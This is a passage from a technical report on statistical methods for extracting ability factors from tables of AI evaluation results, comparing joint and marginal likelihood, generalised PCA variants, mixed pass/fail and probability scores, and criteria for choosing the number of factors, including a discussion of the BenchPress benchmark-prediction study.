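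The classic way to maximise the marginal likelihood, which averages over the factor scores, is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. Each cycle first uses the current loadings to calculate how plausible each possible factor score is for each system. It then updates the loadings as if every system were spread over those scores in proportion to their plausibility. With a standard normal population, the most plausible score for the hand-worked system is 0.44, but scores about 0.4 either side also contribute to the update.

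The averaging takes a lot of computation because it usually needs a grid of possible scores. With 31 points per factor, the grid has 961 points for two factors and 28.6 million for five. Chen and Zhang consider the basic method barely feasible beyond about five factors. They prefer stochastic EM, which draws one random set of scores per system in each cycle and averages the parameter estimates over many cycles. Arai's Gaussian-Grassmann model needs no approximation because its average has an exact formula.

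Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated pass/fail tables with two factors. Marginal likelihood recovered the loadings better in the smaller tables, but joint likelihood did better in the larger ones. The loadings from marginal likelihood eventually got worse as the tables grew, possibly because the grid was too coarse. Joint likelihood always recovered the probabilities of passing more accurately. It was also much faster, taking a median of 80 seconds for 5,000 rows by 500 columns, while marginal likelihood took over 2,000 seconds. The smallest table had 1,000 rows, far more than most AI evaluations have, so the comparison does not show which method is better for 50 or 100 systems.

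Uncertainty is harder to estimate than the parameters. In 2020, Chen and Zhang considered efficient estimation well solved, but not the construction of confidence intervals for large tables. Cui and Xu have since derived approximate normal distributions for joint estimates in a model that allows a different distribution for each column. Their results apply when the table has many rows and many columns. For a smaller table, it is probably safer to simulate new results from the fitted model and refit the model to them.

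### Landgraf and Lee's projection

The linear formula of Landgraf and Lee also avoids estimating separate factor scores for each system. Landgraf and Lee, in *Generalized Principal Component Analysis*, extend it from binary tables to tables in which each column has its own distribution. They start from the saturated model, which fits every cell perfectly. Its natural parameter $\tilde\theta_{ij}$ is the result itself for a Gaussian column. For a pass/fail column it is $m$ or $-m$, the large numbers that stand in for infinite log-odds. The fitted natural parameters for system $i$ are

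$$\hat\theta_i=\mu+UU^{\mathsf T}(\tilde\theta_i-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ holds the intercepts and $U$ is a matrix of loadings whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1. The factor scores are $U^{\mathsf T}(\tilde\theta_i-\mu)$.

Suppose two tasks have intercepts of 0 and loadings of 0.6 and 0.8, and $m=4$. A new system passes the first task and fails the second, so its saturated parameters are 4 and −4. Its factor score is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 4 = −0.8, and its fitted log-odds are −0.48 and −0.64. The factorisation in the previous sections would need a small logistic regression to score the same system. Skipping that regression matters for a service with millions of users, but saves a negligible amount of computation for a few new AI systems. A more useful benefit is that the constant $m$ limits the scores, so they can't be infinite. Landgraf and Lee choose $m$ by cross-validation, trying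 several values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out results.

One drawback of the method for evaluation tables is that it sets the saturated parameter of an empty cell to the column's intercept, so the cell adds nothing to the factor score. If ten tasks have equal loadings and intercepts of 0, and $m=4$, a system that passes all ten scores 12.6, while one that attempts only five and passes them all scores 6.3. When older systems have more gaps, this pulls their scores towards the middle, much as filling the gaps with column means does.

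The other drawback is that the fit depends on the scale of the continuous columns. Because $UU^{\mathsf T}$ is symmetric, a task's coefficient in the fitted accuracy on a benchmark equals the accuracy's coefficient in the task's fitted log-odds. If accuracies vary by 0.1 and the saturated log-odds are 4 and −4, a coefficient small enough to fit the accuracies leaves the benchmark with almost no effect on the factor scores. Landgraf and Lee normalise the columns' deviances, but this does not rescale the values that enter the projection. An analyst should therefore put continuous columns on a comparable scale before fitting.

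### MTPCA: factors from averages and covariances

MTPCA, the mixed-type method of Heinonen and Virta, calculates the loadings directly instead of searching for them. It assumes normal factor scores, estimates the covariance between every two columns' natural parameters from simple averages, and applies ordinary PCA to the resulting matrix to get the loadings. The covariances have explicit formulas, except those between two pass/fail columns, which need a numerical solution. For example, for a continuous column and a pass/fail column with pass rate $r$, the method multiplies the observed covariance by $\sqrt{1+q^2}/\varphi(q)$, where $q=\Phi^{-1}(r)$ is the probit transform of $r$. The analyst then finds each system's factor scores by maximising a function with a single peak, so the answer does not depend on the starting point.

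In simulations with 250 or 1,500 rows and eight columns, MTPCA recovered the loadings better than ordinary PCA on standardised columns, and its recovery improved with more rows while that of ordinary PCA did not. But only one of the eight columns was binary, so these simulations are weak evidence of how MTPCA would perform on a table made up mostly of pass/fail tasks.

Such a table may well cause problems. The average of a pass/fail column is a single number, so it cannot determine both the mean and the variance of the column's natural parameter. Heinonen and Virta resolve this by setting the variance to $q^2$. The variance is then 4.2 for a task that 98% of systems pass, 0.06 for one that 60% pass, and zero for one that exactly half pass. The tasks that best separate average systems would therefore have almost no influence on the factors.

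Their example fits this explanation. They extracted three components from 15 yes/no traits of 101 animals, allowing five non-zero loadings in each. The first component was almost entirely the trait "venomous", which few animals have. Hair, eggs and milk, which divide the animals more evenly, had loadings of zero on all three components. For evaluation tables with many pass/fail columns, I would use MTPCA only with a different constraint.

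### Two typical tables

According to Chen and Zhang, the average squared error of the joint estimates falls in inverse proportion to the smaller of the table's two dimensions. A table of 50 systems by 5,000 pass/fail tasks has over 60 times as many cells as a table of 100 systems by 40 benchmarks, but its smaller dimension is 50, not much larger than the other's 40. The extra tasks make the factor scores more accurate but not the loadings, because each task's loadings still depend on 50 results.

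In the 50 × 5,000 table, if tasks supply 0.15 units of information each on average, a system's score has a standard error of about 0.04. A loading has a standard error of about 0.28 even if every system has a 50% chance of passing the task. Joint likelihood with a ridge penalty on the loadings suits this table. Averaging over factor scores would gain little because the scores are already precise, and it could do harm because a grid of 31 points from −4 to 4 has gaps of 0.27, about seven times the scores' standard error. It would be better to average over the tasks' loadings, treating them as random draws and the 50 systems as fixed. Tasks are often closer to a random sample than systems are, but this approach would usually require custom code.

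For 100 systems and 40 columns, marginal likelihood is the better default if two or three factors are enough. With three factors, joint likelihood estimates 300 factor scores from only 4,000 cells. If all the columns were continuous, its average squared residual would understate the noise variance by about 11%. How much the methods differ depends on what the columns contain. If they are single tasks, each factor score has a standard error of about 0.4, so it matters that marginal likelihood averages over the scores. If they are benchmark averages with 5 units of information each, the standard error falls to 0.07, and penalised joint likelihood should give similar loadings to marginal likelihood.

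| Method | 50 systems × 5,000 tasks | 100 systems × 40 benchmarks | Empty cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised joint likelihood | Best default | Good if the columns are precise averages | Skips them |
| Marginal likelihood | Little benefit, and needs a fine grid | Best default with few factors | Skips them, but the population should depend on release date if the gaps do |
| Landgraf and Lee's projection | Possible, but repeatedly decomposes a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix | Reasonable if nearly complete and well scaled | Pulls scores towards the middle |
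| MTPCA | Unsuitable with its present constraint | Possible if most columns are continuous | No built-in treatment |

### Software

*Stochastic gradient descent estimation of generalized matrix factorization models* (Castiglione, Segers and colleagues, 2024) compares R packages, none of which covers everything a mixed evaluation table needs. GFM handles Gaussian, binomial and Poisson data but not missing values. The paper's own package, sgdGMF, handles missing values and many distributions, but its model uses one distribution for the whole table. sgdGMF updates the parameters from small random portions of the data, which helps with biological tables of millions of cells, but a table of 250,000 evaluation results is small enough for ordinary alternating minimisation.

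For pass/fail and rating columns, mirt is the most established R package for marginal likelihood. It includes stochastic EM, but it failed to converge on four large sets of language-model results. The package mirtjml implements the bounded joint method for pass/fail data. R-universe's *R Package logisticPCA* page documents software for binary tables and uses the name "logistic SVD" for the older factorisation to distinguish it from Landgraf and Lee's projection. Code for the general projection and for MTPCA is on GitHub but may not be maintained.

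The generalised low-rank model in H2O, an open-source machine-learning platform, is the closest ready-made option for a mixed table with gaps. It accepts a different loss for each column and skips empty cells, but it does not estimate dispersions, so the analyst has to rescale the continuous columns to give them suitable weights. Alternatively, the analyst can code the six steps at the start of this section in a few dozen lines in any language with a regression routine. Whichever program the analyst uses, it is worth checking that it recovers known factors from a simulated table with the same gaps as the real one.

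## Experiments that combine pass/fail and continuous results

Fitting pass/fail and continuous results together could allow comparisons between systems whose results exist in only one format, and the continuous results may make the estimates more precise. Few experiments test either benefit directly. The most thorough is *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, in which Masayuki Takayama and Shohei Shimizu combine pass/fail answers with the probabilities that models assign to the correct option.

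### A shared curve for answers and probabilities

Takayama and Shimizu use the two-parameter IRT model and assume that pass/fail results and continuous scores have the same expected value, so if a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, the probability it assigns to the correct option must also average 0.7. Fractional quasi-likelihood allows the binomial formula to be used for both. A cell with one success in two attempts and a recorded probability of 0.7 therefore counts as 1.7 successes in three attempts.

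Under this assumption, a probability can't be noisier than a pass/fail result. A number $q$ between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so if its mean is $\mu$, its variance is at most $\mu-\mu^2=\mu(1-\mu)$, the variance of a pass/fail result. The probabilities in Takayama and Shimizu's simulations have much less variance than this limit. At an expected value of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.11 for a probability and 0.5 for a pass/fail result, so one probability is about as precise as the average of 21 pass/fail attempts.

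The simulation had 100 models answer 100 questions, with five repeats in each available format and 100 runs of each of four conditions. The errors in the table are approximations calculated from the simulation's noise levels, for questions that models answer correctly half the time.

| Results available | Error in question parameters (pass/fail only = 1) |
|---|---|
| Pass/fail only | 1.00 |
| Pass/fail for about half the models, probabilities for the rest | 0.72 |
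| Both formats for every model | 0.51 |
| Probabilities only | 0.22 |

The simulated errors had the same order. Estimates were therefore worse for models with both formats than for models with probabilities alone, despite twice as many observations, because the fit weights every observation equally. The average of five probabilities has a standard deviation of 0.049, and averaging in five pass/fail results raises this to 0.114. Weighting each observation by its precision would give 0.048, so the pass/fail results can help, but only slightly.

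Takayama and Shimizu then added new models to an existing sample of 100 with pass/fail results. Adding 50 models with probabilities gave slightly smaller standard errors for the question parameters than adding another 100 with pass/fail results. The calculation behind the table also gives a lower error, by about 5%. It implies that fitting only the 50 models with probabilities would more than halve the error, again because of the equal weights.

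Adding pass/fail models to 100 probability models made the estimates of the question parameters less accurate at first, and the error fell only as the pass/fail sample grew. By the same calculation, the error peaks at 2.3 times its original size after about 90 additions and returns to its starting level after about 1,900. The estimated abilities of the original models changed little in either experiment because those models had answered no new questions.

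Dividing each format's terms by its dispersion would prevent this loss of accuracy if the expected values are equal. Another option, which Takayama and Shimizu mention, is to estimate the question parameters from the probability models and then hold them fixed while scoring the rest.

The harm from equal weighting depends on how precise the probabilities are. With equal numbers of observations in each format, it does harm only if a pass/fail result has more than three times the variance of a probability. The simulation uses a ratio of about 21, based partly on how much token probabilities vary between repeated runs. This variation is smaller than the noise around a shared curve, so the ratio in real data should be smaller.

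### MMLU results from two sources

Takayama and Shimizu also combined two public collections of MMLU results. The Open LLM Leaderboard supplied option probabilities, and HELM, a Stanford evaluation project, supplied pass/fail answers. Together they cover 6,544 model entries, of which 6,465 appear only on the leaderboard, 57 only in HELM and 22 in both. HELM adds models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, for which the leaderboard has no probabilities. The researchers fitted each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately.

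The 22 shared models allow a direct comparison of the two formats. The table gives typical standard errors of these models' abilities, with the question parameters held fixed. Abilities have a standard deviation of 1 among the leaderboard models.

| Subject | Probabilities only | Pass/fail only | Both, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects pooled | 0.126 | 0.502 | 0.175 |
| Professional law (1,534 questions) | 0.031 | 0.084 | 0.043 |
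| Abstract algebra (100 questions) | 0.186 | 0.512 | 0.280 |
| Medical genetics (100 questions) | 0.203 | 1.904 | 0.303 |

In every subject, the combined data gave more precise estimates than pass/fail results alone but less precise estimates than probabilities alone. In professional law, one probability gave about as much information as seven pass/fail results, a third of the advantage in the simulation. Precision weighting would have reduced the standard error in professional law to about 0.029, assuming that the two formats measure the same ability. Allowing for uncertainty in the question parameters raises the pooled figure for the combined data from 0.175 to 0.239.

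The assumption of equal expected values did not hold well. The shared models' estimated abilities tended to be higher with HELM's answers than with the leaderboard's probabilities. Takayama and Shimizu then converted the probabilities to pass/fail results by treating each model's most probable option as its answer. The resulting accuracy was much closer to HELM's, so this rounding, which raised the models' scores on average, probably explains much of the difference. Prompts also differed between the sources, and the remaining gaps varied in size and direction across models and subjects.

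This shift matters for comparisons between models that appear in only one source. A model with only HELM results gets a higher ability estimate than its probabilities would have given, so the joint scale favours GPT-4 Turbo over a leaderboard model of equal ability. The standard errors measure only noise, so they don't reflect this bias.

The problem arises only in tables that mix formats within a column. If every column has a single format, each column's intercept and loading can absorb most of the difference. Giving the HELM version of each question separate parameters would do the same here, but 79 models are too few to estimate thousands of extra parameters well. A reasonable compromise would be to use the 22 shared models to estimate one intercept shift and one multiplier for all HELM entries in a subject. Those 22 models are all open, so the correction may not apply to closed ones.

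### What continuous scores add on their own

*BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026) compares the pass/fail and continuous formats on the same benchmarks, but never mixes them in one fit. The method estimates a model's average score on a benchmark from its results on a subset of the questions and the complete results of earlier reference models. It groups questions together if each reference model had the same result on all of them, and gives the new model a separate ability for each group. These abilities have a joint normal distribution, with higher correlations between groups on which the reference models had similar results. The method models each score as the new model's ability for that question's group plus Gaussian noise.

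The table shows how the prediction error changed when Cordero Encinar and colleagues replaced pass/fail scores with continuous ones. The continuous score is the probability assigned to the correct answer. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and MuSR contains multistep reasoning problems.

| Benchmark | Group-ability model | Average of a random subset | One-ability IRT |
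|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 61.5 → 30.6 | 76.5 → 45.3 | 89.6 → 81.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 30.2 → 13.1 | 40.2 → 27.8 | 46.4 → 66.4 |
| BBH | 31.7 → 13.0 | 50.4 → 35.2 | 51.0 → 61.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.5 → 26.0 | 56.1 → 47.7 | 44.2 → 46.1 |
| MuSR | 47.9 → 27.8 | 69.3 → 50.7 | 84.5 → 57.4 |

Using continuous instead of pass/fail scores cut the group-ability model's error by between 29% and 59%, partly because the method then predicts average probability instead of accuracy. Average probability is easier to predict because probabilities vary less from question to question, and even a plain average of random questions has 15% to 41% less error. The rest of the gain seems to come from richer information. With pass/fail scores, many questions on MMLU-Pro, ARC-Challenge and MuSR had identical results from the reference models, so the method had to choose questions at random instead of picking the most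 informative ones.

The last column is more relevant to factor extraction. Continuous scores increased the one-ability model's error on three of the five benchmarks, and on all five when the new models were much stronger than the reference models. One explanation is that departures from a single ability are harder to detect in noisy pass/fail data than in precise scores. But the continuous version also uses a beta distribution, which has its own estimation problems, so the comparison doesn't establish that assuming one ability caused the larger errors.

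Balkır and colleagues also use one ability, with their normal distribution whose variance is $k\mu(1-\mu)$. They tested 21 models on five text-generation datasets, covering summarisation, translation, question answering and the detection of personal information. Their method chooses each question to be as informative as possible about the model being tested, and stops once it can separate neighbouring models in the ranking. Using 2% of the questions, it reached a Kendall's tau of 0.75 with the full ranking (1 would be perfect agreement), which is 0.13 higher than random sampling with the same number of questions. The 2% excludes the initial runs of other models on every question, which the savings offset after about 70 evaluations.

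That gain is measured against random sampling, so it does not show how much continuous scores add to pass/fail ones. The method also gives every question the same loading and discards questions on which stronger models score lower. This is sensible for ranking models, but it would remove evidence of a second factor.

### A mixed model tested one format at a time

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a unified framework for data-efficient evaluation of large language models*, come closest to a mixed model with more than one dimension. The ability of model $i$ on benchmark $m$ is a general ability plus an offset, $f_{im}=g_i+u_{im}$, and the offsets for different benchmarks can be correlated. The log-odds of passing a pass/fail question $j$ are $a_jf_{im}-b_j$. For a continuous score, the logit of the score is normally distributed with the same expression as its mean, and each question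 has its own noise variance. Each question has only one format, so the model does not require the two formats to have equal expected values.

Liao and colleagues' data cover 70 models and 8,918 questions. Three benchmarks are pass/fail: MMLU, CSQA (commonsense) and C-Eval (Chinese-language). The other two, XSUM (summarisation) and WMT20 (translation), have continuous scores. But they fitted the three pass/fail benchmarks together and the two continuous ones together, and report no fit that includes both formats. They also do not compare continuous scores with pass/fail versions of the same results.

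The results do support combining benchmarks of the same format. The joint fit predicted held-out answers on the three pass/fail benchmarks better than standard IRT did, and combining the continuous benchmarks clearly improved predictions on WMT20. The general ability from the pass/fail fit had a rank correlation of 0.836 with human preference ratings for 40 of the models, only slightly higher than the 0.812 for average accuracy on C-Eval alone.

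The offsets are harder to interpret. Accuracies on the three benchmarks had correlations above 0.7, but the estimated offsets for C-Eval and CSQA were negatively correlated, which Liao and colleagues regard as closer to the true relationship. The data cannot establish the sign of this correlation. Suppose the abilities on three benchmarks all have correlations of 0.8 and, as in their model, the general ability has a variance of 1. If each benchmark ability has a variance of 1.2, the covariances are 0.96, and subtracting the general ability leaves offsets with variances of 0.2 and covariances of −0.04, which is a correlation of −0.2. If each benchmark ability has a variance of 2, the offsets' correlation is +0.6. Smaller loadings can compensate exactly for the larger variance, so both versions fit the data equally well and the choice between them depends on the prior distribution of the loadings.

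A related version of the model combines seven metrics for the same text, and differences between their scales may distort the results. The reported offsets for BLEU, which measures overlapping phrases, and BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, are negatively correlated. But each question has a single difficulty for all the metrics, and BLEU scores are usually much lower than BERTScores. The offsets, which have a prior mean of zero, would then have to be negative for BLEU and positive for BERTScore in nearly every evaluated model. That alone could produce the negative correlation, unless the researchers put the metrics on a common scale first. Giving each question a separate difficulty for each metric would avoid the problem.

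### Several factors and both formats

Most of these experiments fit a single ability. The extra dimensions in Liao and colleagues' model correspond to benchmarks chosen in advance, and those in *BayesAME* correspond to groups of questions, so neither experiment tests whether a few shared factors emerge from a mixed table. *JE-IRT* (2025) represents abilities geometrically, with different directions for different skills, but its main experiments use pass/fail results, and an appendix explores a version for probabilities. The FrontierCS 2 analysis combines pass/fail results with continuous margins but fits one ability per agent.

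No study discussed here extracts several free factors from real AI results in both formats and tests whether combining the formats improves those factors. The direct evidence for several factors comes from simulations by Udell and colleagues and by Anderson-Bergman and colleagues, in which treating each format suitably improved the prediction of missing entries. The simulated tables were built to follow low-rank models and contained no AI results.

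The MMLU data give some reason to try more than one factor. Takayama and Shimizu did not allow negative discriminations, and 3,697 of the 14,042 questions had an estimated discrimination of exactly zero. These included 392 of the 895 questions in moral scenarios, but only 5 of the 193 in high school government and politics. Some of these questions may have wrong answer keys or be too hard for nearly every model, but others may depend on an ability that the single factor misses. In government and politics, models with similar average probabilities also fell into distinct bands of estimated ability, and one band consisted mostly of models derived from Mistral models.

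Takayama and Shimizu examined this further with principal components. They extended tetrachoric correlations to probabilities by converting each question's probabilities to rank-based normal scores. In high school psychology, the first component accounted for 64% of the variance and was 12.7 times as large as the second. In abstract algebra, it accounted for 26% and was only 1.7 times as large.

However, the format strongly affects these percentages. In a simulation with 100 models, 100 questions and only one ability, the first component accounted for 49% of the variance with pass/fail results and 100% with exact probabilities. When half the models had pass/fail results and the other half had probabilities, the figure was 99%. An analyst comparing the pass/fail and probability versions might therefore conclude that they had different numbers of factors, although the same ability generated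 both.

Takayama and Shimizu leave a multidimensional version of their model to future work. Cordero Encinar and colleagues have already collected data that could directly test whether continuous columns help to recover shared factors. Their data include both pass/fail results and probabilities for between 102 and 288 models on each of five benchmarks. An analyst could take the models common to all five, keep some benchmarks as pass/fail, use probabilities for the others, and fit one, two and three factors. If the continuous columns help, these fits should predict held-out pass/fail results better than fits in which every column is pass/fail.

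## Choosing the number of factors

Analysts using ordinary PCA often choose the number of components from a scree plot, which shows each component's variance in descending order. They look for where the curve flattens, or keep enough components to explain, say, 90% of the variance. Both methods depend on the fact that, in ordinary PCA, the total variance divides exactly into one part per component and the best fit with two components contains the best fit with one.

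Generalised PCA has no common total variance to divide among the factors. The variance of a pass/fail entry is $p(1-p)$, which changes with the fitted probability $p$, while the variance of a continuous column is in that column's own squared units. The solutions also need not be nested, so adding a factor can change the earlier ones. Chiquet, Mariadassou and Robin (2017), in *Variational inference for probabilistic Poisson PCA*, attribute this to the lack of an equivalent of the Eckart–Young theorem, which guarantees that ordinary PCA can build its solution one component at a time.

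A small example shows how nesting fails. Two systems attempt three benchmarks, with the same number of attempts in every cell. System A succeeds on 90%, 50% and 90% of attempts, and system B on 50%, 90% and 90%. A model with two factors and no intercepts reproduces these rates exactly, with log-odds of 2.20, 0 and 2.20 for A and 0, 2.20 and 2.20 for B. In both rows the third number is the sum of the first two, so the loadings of any factor in this fit must have the same property, whatever axes the analyst chooses. The best one-factor fit gives both systems the same factor score and predicts the average rate on each benchmark: 70%, 70% and 90%. The corresponding log-odds are 0.85, 0.85 and 2.20. The third is not the sum of the first two, so the single factor is neither one of the two factors nor a mixture of them.

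The analyst has to fit the model separately for each number of factors, because deleting the last factor from a five-factor fit does not give the best four-factor fit.

### Share of deviance explained

The closest substitute for variance explained is the share of deviance explained,

$$R_K = 1-\frac{D_K}{D_0},$$

where $D_K$ is the deviance of the fit with $K$ factors and $D_0$ is the deviance with intercepts only. For Gaussian columns with equal noise this is exactly the percentage of variance explained, as *Probabilistic Count Matrix Factorization for Single Cell Expression Data Analysis* (2017) shows. Landgraf and Lee suggest plotting $(D_{K-1}-D_K)/D_0$ against $K$ in place of a scree plot. Because the solutions are not nested, this quantity describes the gain from moving to a larger model, and does not belong to any particular factor.

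The usual thresholds for the share of deviance explained do not apply to single pass/fail attempts, whose outcomes are partly random even when the model is perfect. Suppose half the systems have a 70% chance of passing every task and the other half a 30% chance. A model with exactly these probabilities explains only 12% of the deviance if each cell holds one attempt, but 94% if each cell holds 100. In a mixed table, it is better to report this share separately for each format.

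Chen and Li recommend estimating each continuous column's dispersion once, from the largest model under consideration, and using that value for every rank. If the analyst instead re-estimates a Gaussian column's dispersion at each rank as its average squared residual, the column's scaled deviance always equals its number of entries, however well the factors fit.

MTPCA applies ordinary PCA to a covariance matrix, so Heinonen and Virta can draw a true scree plot. They used one for their animal data and left a formal rule for choosing the number of factors to future work. Under their variance constraint, though, one very easy pass/fail task could produce a large eigenvalue by itself.

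### Information criteria

The deviance falls with every added factor, so the share explained gives no signal to stop. Information criteria add a penalty for complexity. The standard ones, AIC and BIC, may be unsuitable for joint likelihood because the number of unknowns grows with the table. Chen and Li propose a criterion for this case. With $N$ systems, $J$ columns, $n$ filled cells and $M$ the larger of $N$ and $J$, the analyst chooses the $K$ that minimises

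$$\mathrm{JIC}(K)=-2\hat\ell_K+K\,M\log\frac{n}{M},$$

where $\hat\ell_K$ is the highest log-likelihood with $K$ factors. An unnecessary factor still fits some noise, and this raises $2\hat\ell_K$ by an amount roughly proportional to $M$. The logarithm makes the penalty grow slightly faster than that, while a strong real factor raises the likelihood by more than the penalty.

Chen and Li applied the criterion to 824 people's answers to 79 yes/no questions from a personality questionnaire designed to measure three traits.

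| Factors | Deviance | Fall from the previous row | Total penalty | JIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63,263 | | 3,600 | 66,864 |
| 2 | 57,683 | 5,580 | 7,201 | 64,884 |
| 3 | 53,883 | 3,800 | 10,801 | 64,684 |
| 4 | 51,225 | 2,658 | 14,402 | 65,627 |
| 5 | 48,812 | 2,413 | 18,002 | 66,814 |

Each additional factor adds a penalty of 3,600. The third factor lowers the deviance by 3,800, slightly more than the penalty, while the fourth lowers it by clearly less than the penalty. This supports using three factors, the same number selected by an earlier cross-validation of the same data.

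The criterion can choose too many or too few factors when tables are small. In simulations with three true factors, it chose too many in 47 of 100 complete tables of 100 rows by 100 columns, and in all 100 when half the cells were missing. In tables of 500 by 100 with half the cells missing and one factor weaker than the others, it chose too few 98 times. The errors disappeared when tables had at least 300 rows and 300 columns, but few evaluation tables have 300 distinct systems.

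For the 50 × 5,000 table of pass/fail tasks discussed earlier, the penalty is 5,000 × log 50, or about 19,600 per factor. A factor for an ability that matters for only 500 of the tasks might lower the deviance by about 4,500 by fitting noise in the other 4,500 tasks. To offset the penalty, it would have to lower the deviance by about 15,000 more across the 25,000 cells of the 500 relevant tasks. That is 0.6 per cell, over 40% of the per-cell deviance of a task that half the systems pass. The criterion would probably miss most specialised abilities in such a table.

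Treating factor scores as random draws leaves only the loadings and intercepts as parameters and makes ordinary BIC easier to justify. Chiquet and colleagues use it alongside a related criterion, ICL, which adds a penalty for uncertainty about the factor scores.

### Parallel analysis with the right formats

Parallel analysis, introduced in 1965, compares the eigenvalues of the real table with those of random tables of the same size. Chen and Li list it among the methods for linear factor models and warn that these methods work poorly when the link function is curved, the same problem that causes difficulty factors.

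A version for mixed tables extends the earlier check with a simulated one-factor table to any number of factors, and keeps the original formats:

1. Fit $K$ factors to the real table.
2. Simulate many tables from this fit, with the same distributions, numbers of attempts and empty cells.
3. Fit $K$ and $K+1$ factors to each simulated table and record how far the deviance falls.
4. Add another factor only if the deviance of the real table falls by more than it does in, say, 95% of the simulated ones.

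The analyst starts with $K=0$ and repeats the steps until a factor fails. Shuffling each column is quicker but suits only the first factor. A strong general factor leaves less variance for the other factors than a shuffled table has, so a comparison with shuffled data is too strict a test for the second factor.

### Hidden cells and hidden systems

Cross-validation compares ranks by how well they predict results not used in the fit. The analyst hides perhaps 10% of the cells, fits a model of each rank to the rest and calculates the log-likelihood of the hidden results. This likelihood usually rises while added factors capture real structure, then falls as further factors fit noise. Calculating it separately for each format is useful because a gain in the continuous columns can conceal a loss in the pass/fail ones.

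Holding out whole systems tests whether the loadings work for systems outside the table. Landgraf and Lee propose choosing the number of components that best reconstructs the held-out rows. However, their formula calculates a row's factor scores from the same results it then reconstructs. With as many components as columns, it reproduces any row almost perfectly, so this test favours too many components. It is safer to estimate a held-out system's factor scores from some of its results and test the predictions on the rest.

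Hiding cells at random overstates accuracy and selects too high a rank when the table contains near-duplicate rows or columns. Suppose two rows are versions of the same model that share an unusual pattern of strengths. If 10% of cells are hidden, a hidden result for one version has a visible counterpart in the other 90% of the time. A factor that describes only this pair can then improve held-out predictions, although it would be useless for an unrelated system.

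Splitting the table by release date gives a stricter test. The analyst fits the loadings to older systems only, then uses some of each newer system's results to predict the rest. The fit excludes related systems released after the cut-off, and the newer systems may be stronger than any it includes. This test is also closer to how people would use the model.

### BenchPress: two factors for 133 benchmarks

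Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) applied several of these tests to public results for frontier models in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks from developers' reports and leaderboards, but these filled only 7.6% of the cells in the model-by-benchmark table. After merging variants of the same model or benchmark, they kept models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8. This left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 2,604 scores filling 23.3% of the cells.

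To choose the number of factors, they hid some scores and predicted them with Soft-Impute. This method fills the gaps with guesses, fits a low-rank approximation, replaces the guesses with values from the approximation, and repeats. The median percentage error was lowest with two factors, both on raw scores and after a logit transform.

They also looked for sets of models with scores on all the same benchmarks, and ran ordinary PCA on these complete blocks. The last column of the table gives the smallest share that two components could have in a block of that size.

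| Benchmarks | Models | First component | First two components | Minimum for two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% | 50% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% | 29% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% | 33% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% | 40% |

Two components explain over 90% of the variance in every block, but this is weak evidence for two factors. After centring, six models can differ in at most five directions, so even random scores would give two components a large share. In the block with the most models, one component passes 90%. The blocks show that one direction dominates, but they provide little evidence for choosing between one, two and three factors.

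#### Choosing a prediction method

Zeng and Papailiopoulos then tested every combination of seven score transformations and twelve prediction methods, from column means and nearest neighbours to matrix factorisation and a small neural network. They chose BenchPress, which converts percentage scores to log-odds, standardises each column and fits a rank-2 model by alternating least squares. Its median error on hidden scores was 4.6 percentage points, compared with about 10 for predicting each benchmark's average. Some regression methods had slightly lower percentage errors but left many cells blank.

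"Rank 2" means something different in BenchPress than in the Soft-Impute test. Besides the two factors, BenchPress gives each model an offset that shifts all of that model's predictions by the same amount in standardised units. In this report's terms, the offset is a factor with equal loadings, so BenchPress can have three factors in all. Zeng and Papailiopoulos fixed its rank at 2 because of the Soft-Impute result and did not retune it.

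Two of the other methods had their rank tuned over 1, 2, 3 and 5. For non-negative matrix factorisation, which doesn't allow negative scores or loadings, tuning most often selected rank 1 under each of the seven transformations. For probabilistic matrix factorisation, which penalises large values, it selected 3 or 5. Both methods predicted less accurately than BenchPress, so these results deserve less weight, but the best rank clearly depends on the constraints and penalties in the fit.

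BenchPress models benchmark averages rather than individual pass/fail results. It uses squared error on the transformed scores and gives the same weight to a result on the 6 problems of USAMO 2025, a mathematics competition, as to one on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro. The individual tasks could also have many more factors than the two found among benchmark averages.

#### Predicting newer models

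To check whether near-duplicate models explained the result, Zeng and Papailiopoulos held out the newest 17 models. They then used the older models and two thirds of each held-out model's scores to predict the rest of its scores. Rank 2 was still best on the logit scale, while the first three ranks were about equally good on raw scores.

Splitting by date gives better evidence than the random test, but it does not remove every closely related model. Claude Opus 4.5 was old enough to remain in the table when Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores for Claude Opus 4.6. The split also leaves similar columns in the table. Although they aimed for one column per benchmark family, there are separate columns for MATH and its 500-question subset MATH-500, and for three versions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. A visible score on one version of a benchmark can help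 predict a hidden score on another.

Another test covered 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. BenchPress predicted each model's scores using only models released earlier and one, five or ten of the new model's own scores. The median error was 9.20 points with one score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. Part of this improvement occurs because the revealed scores count as errors of zero. If a model has 25 scores and ten are revealed, the median of all 25 errors is the third smallest of the errors on the 15 predicted scores. The test shows that BenchPress can be useful for new models, but it used rank 2 throughout, so it can't show whether two factors predict them better than one or three.

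An updated table from August 2026 has 129 models and 253 benchmarks, with 15.0% of the cells filled. The same predictor, again with its rank fixed at 2, had a median error of 4.43 points.

### The best rank for prediction and the number of abilities

Missing scores can be predicted well without choosing a number of factors. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the known scores of a model and of five similar ones, and asked it to estimate a missing score. Its median error was 4.70 points with names hidden, almost the same as BenchPress's, and 3.50 with names visible. In *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) used a neural network that does not assume a fixed rank. They trained it to fill gaps in artificial tables and applied it to several real ones, including an earlier BenchPress table.

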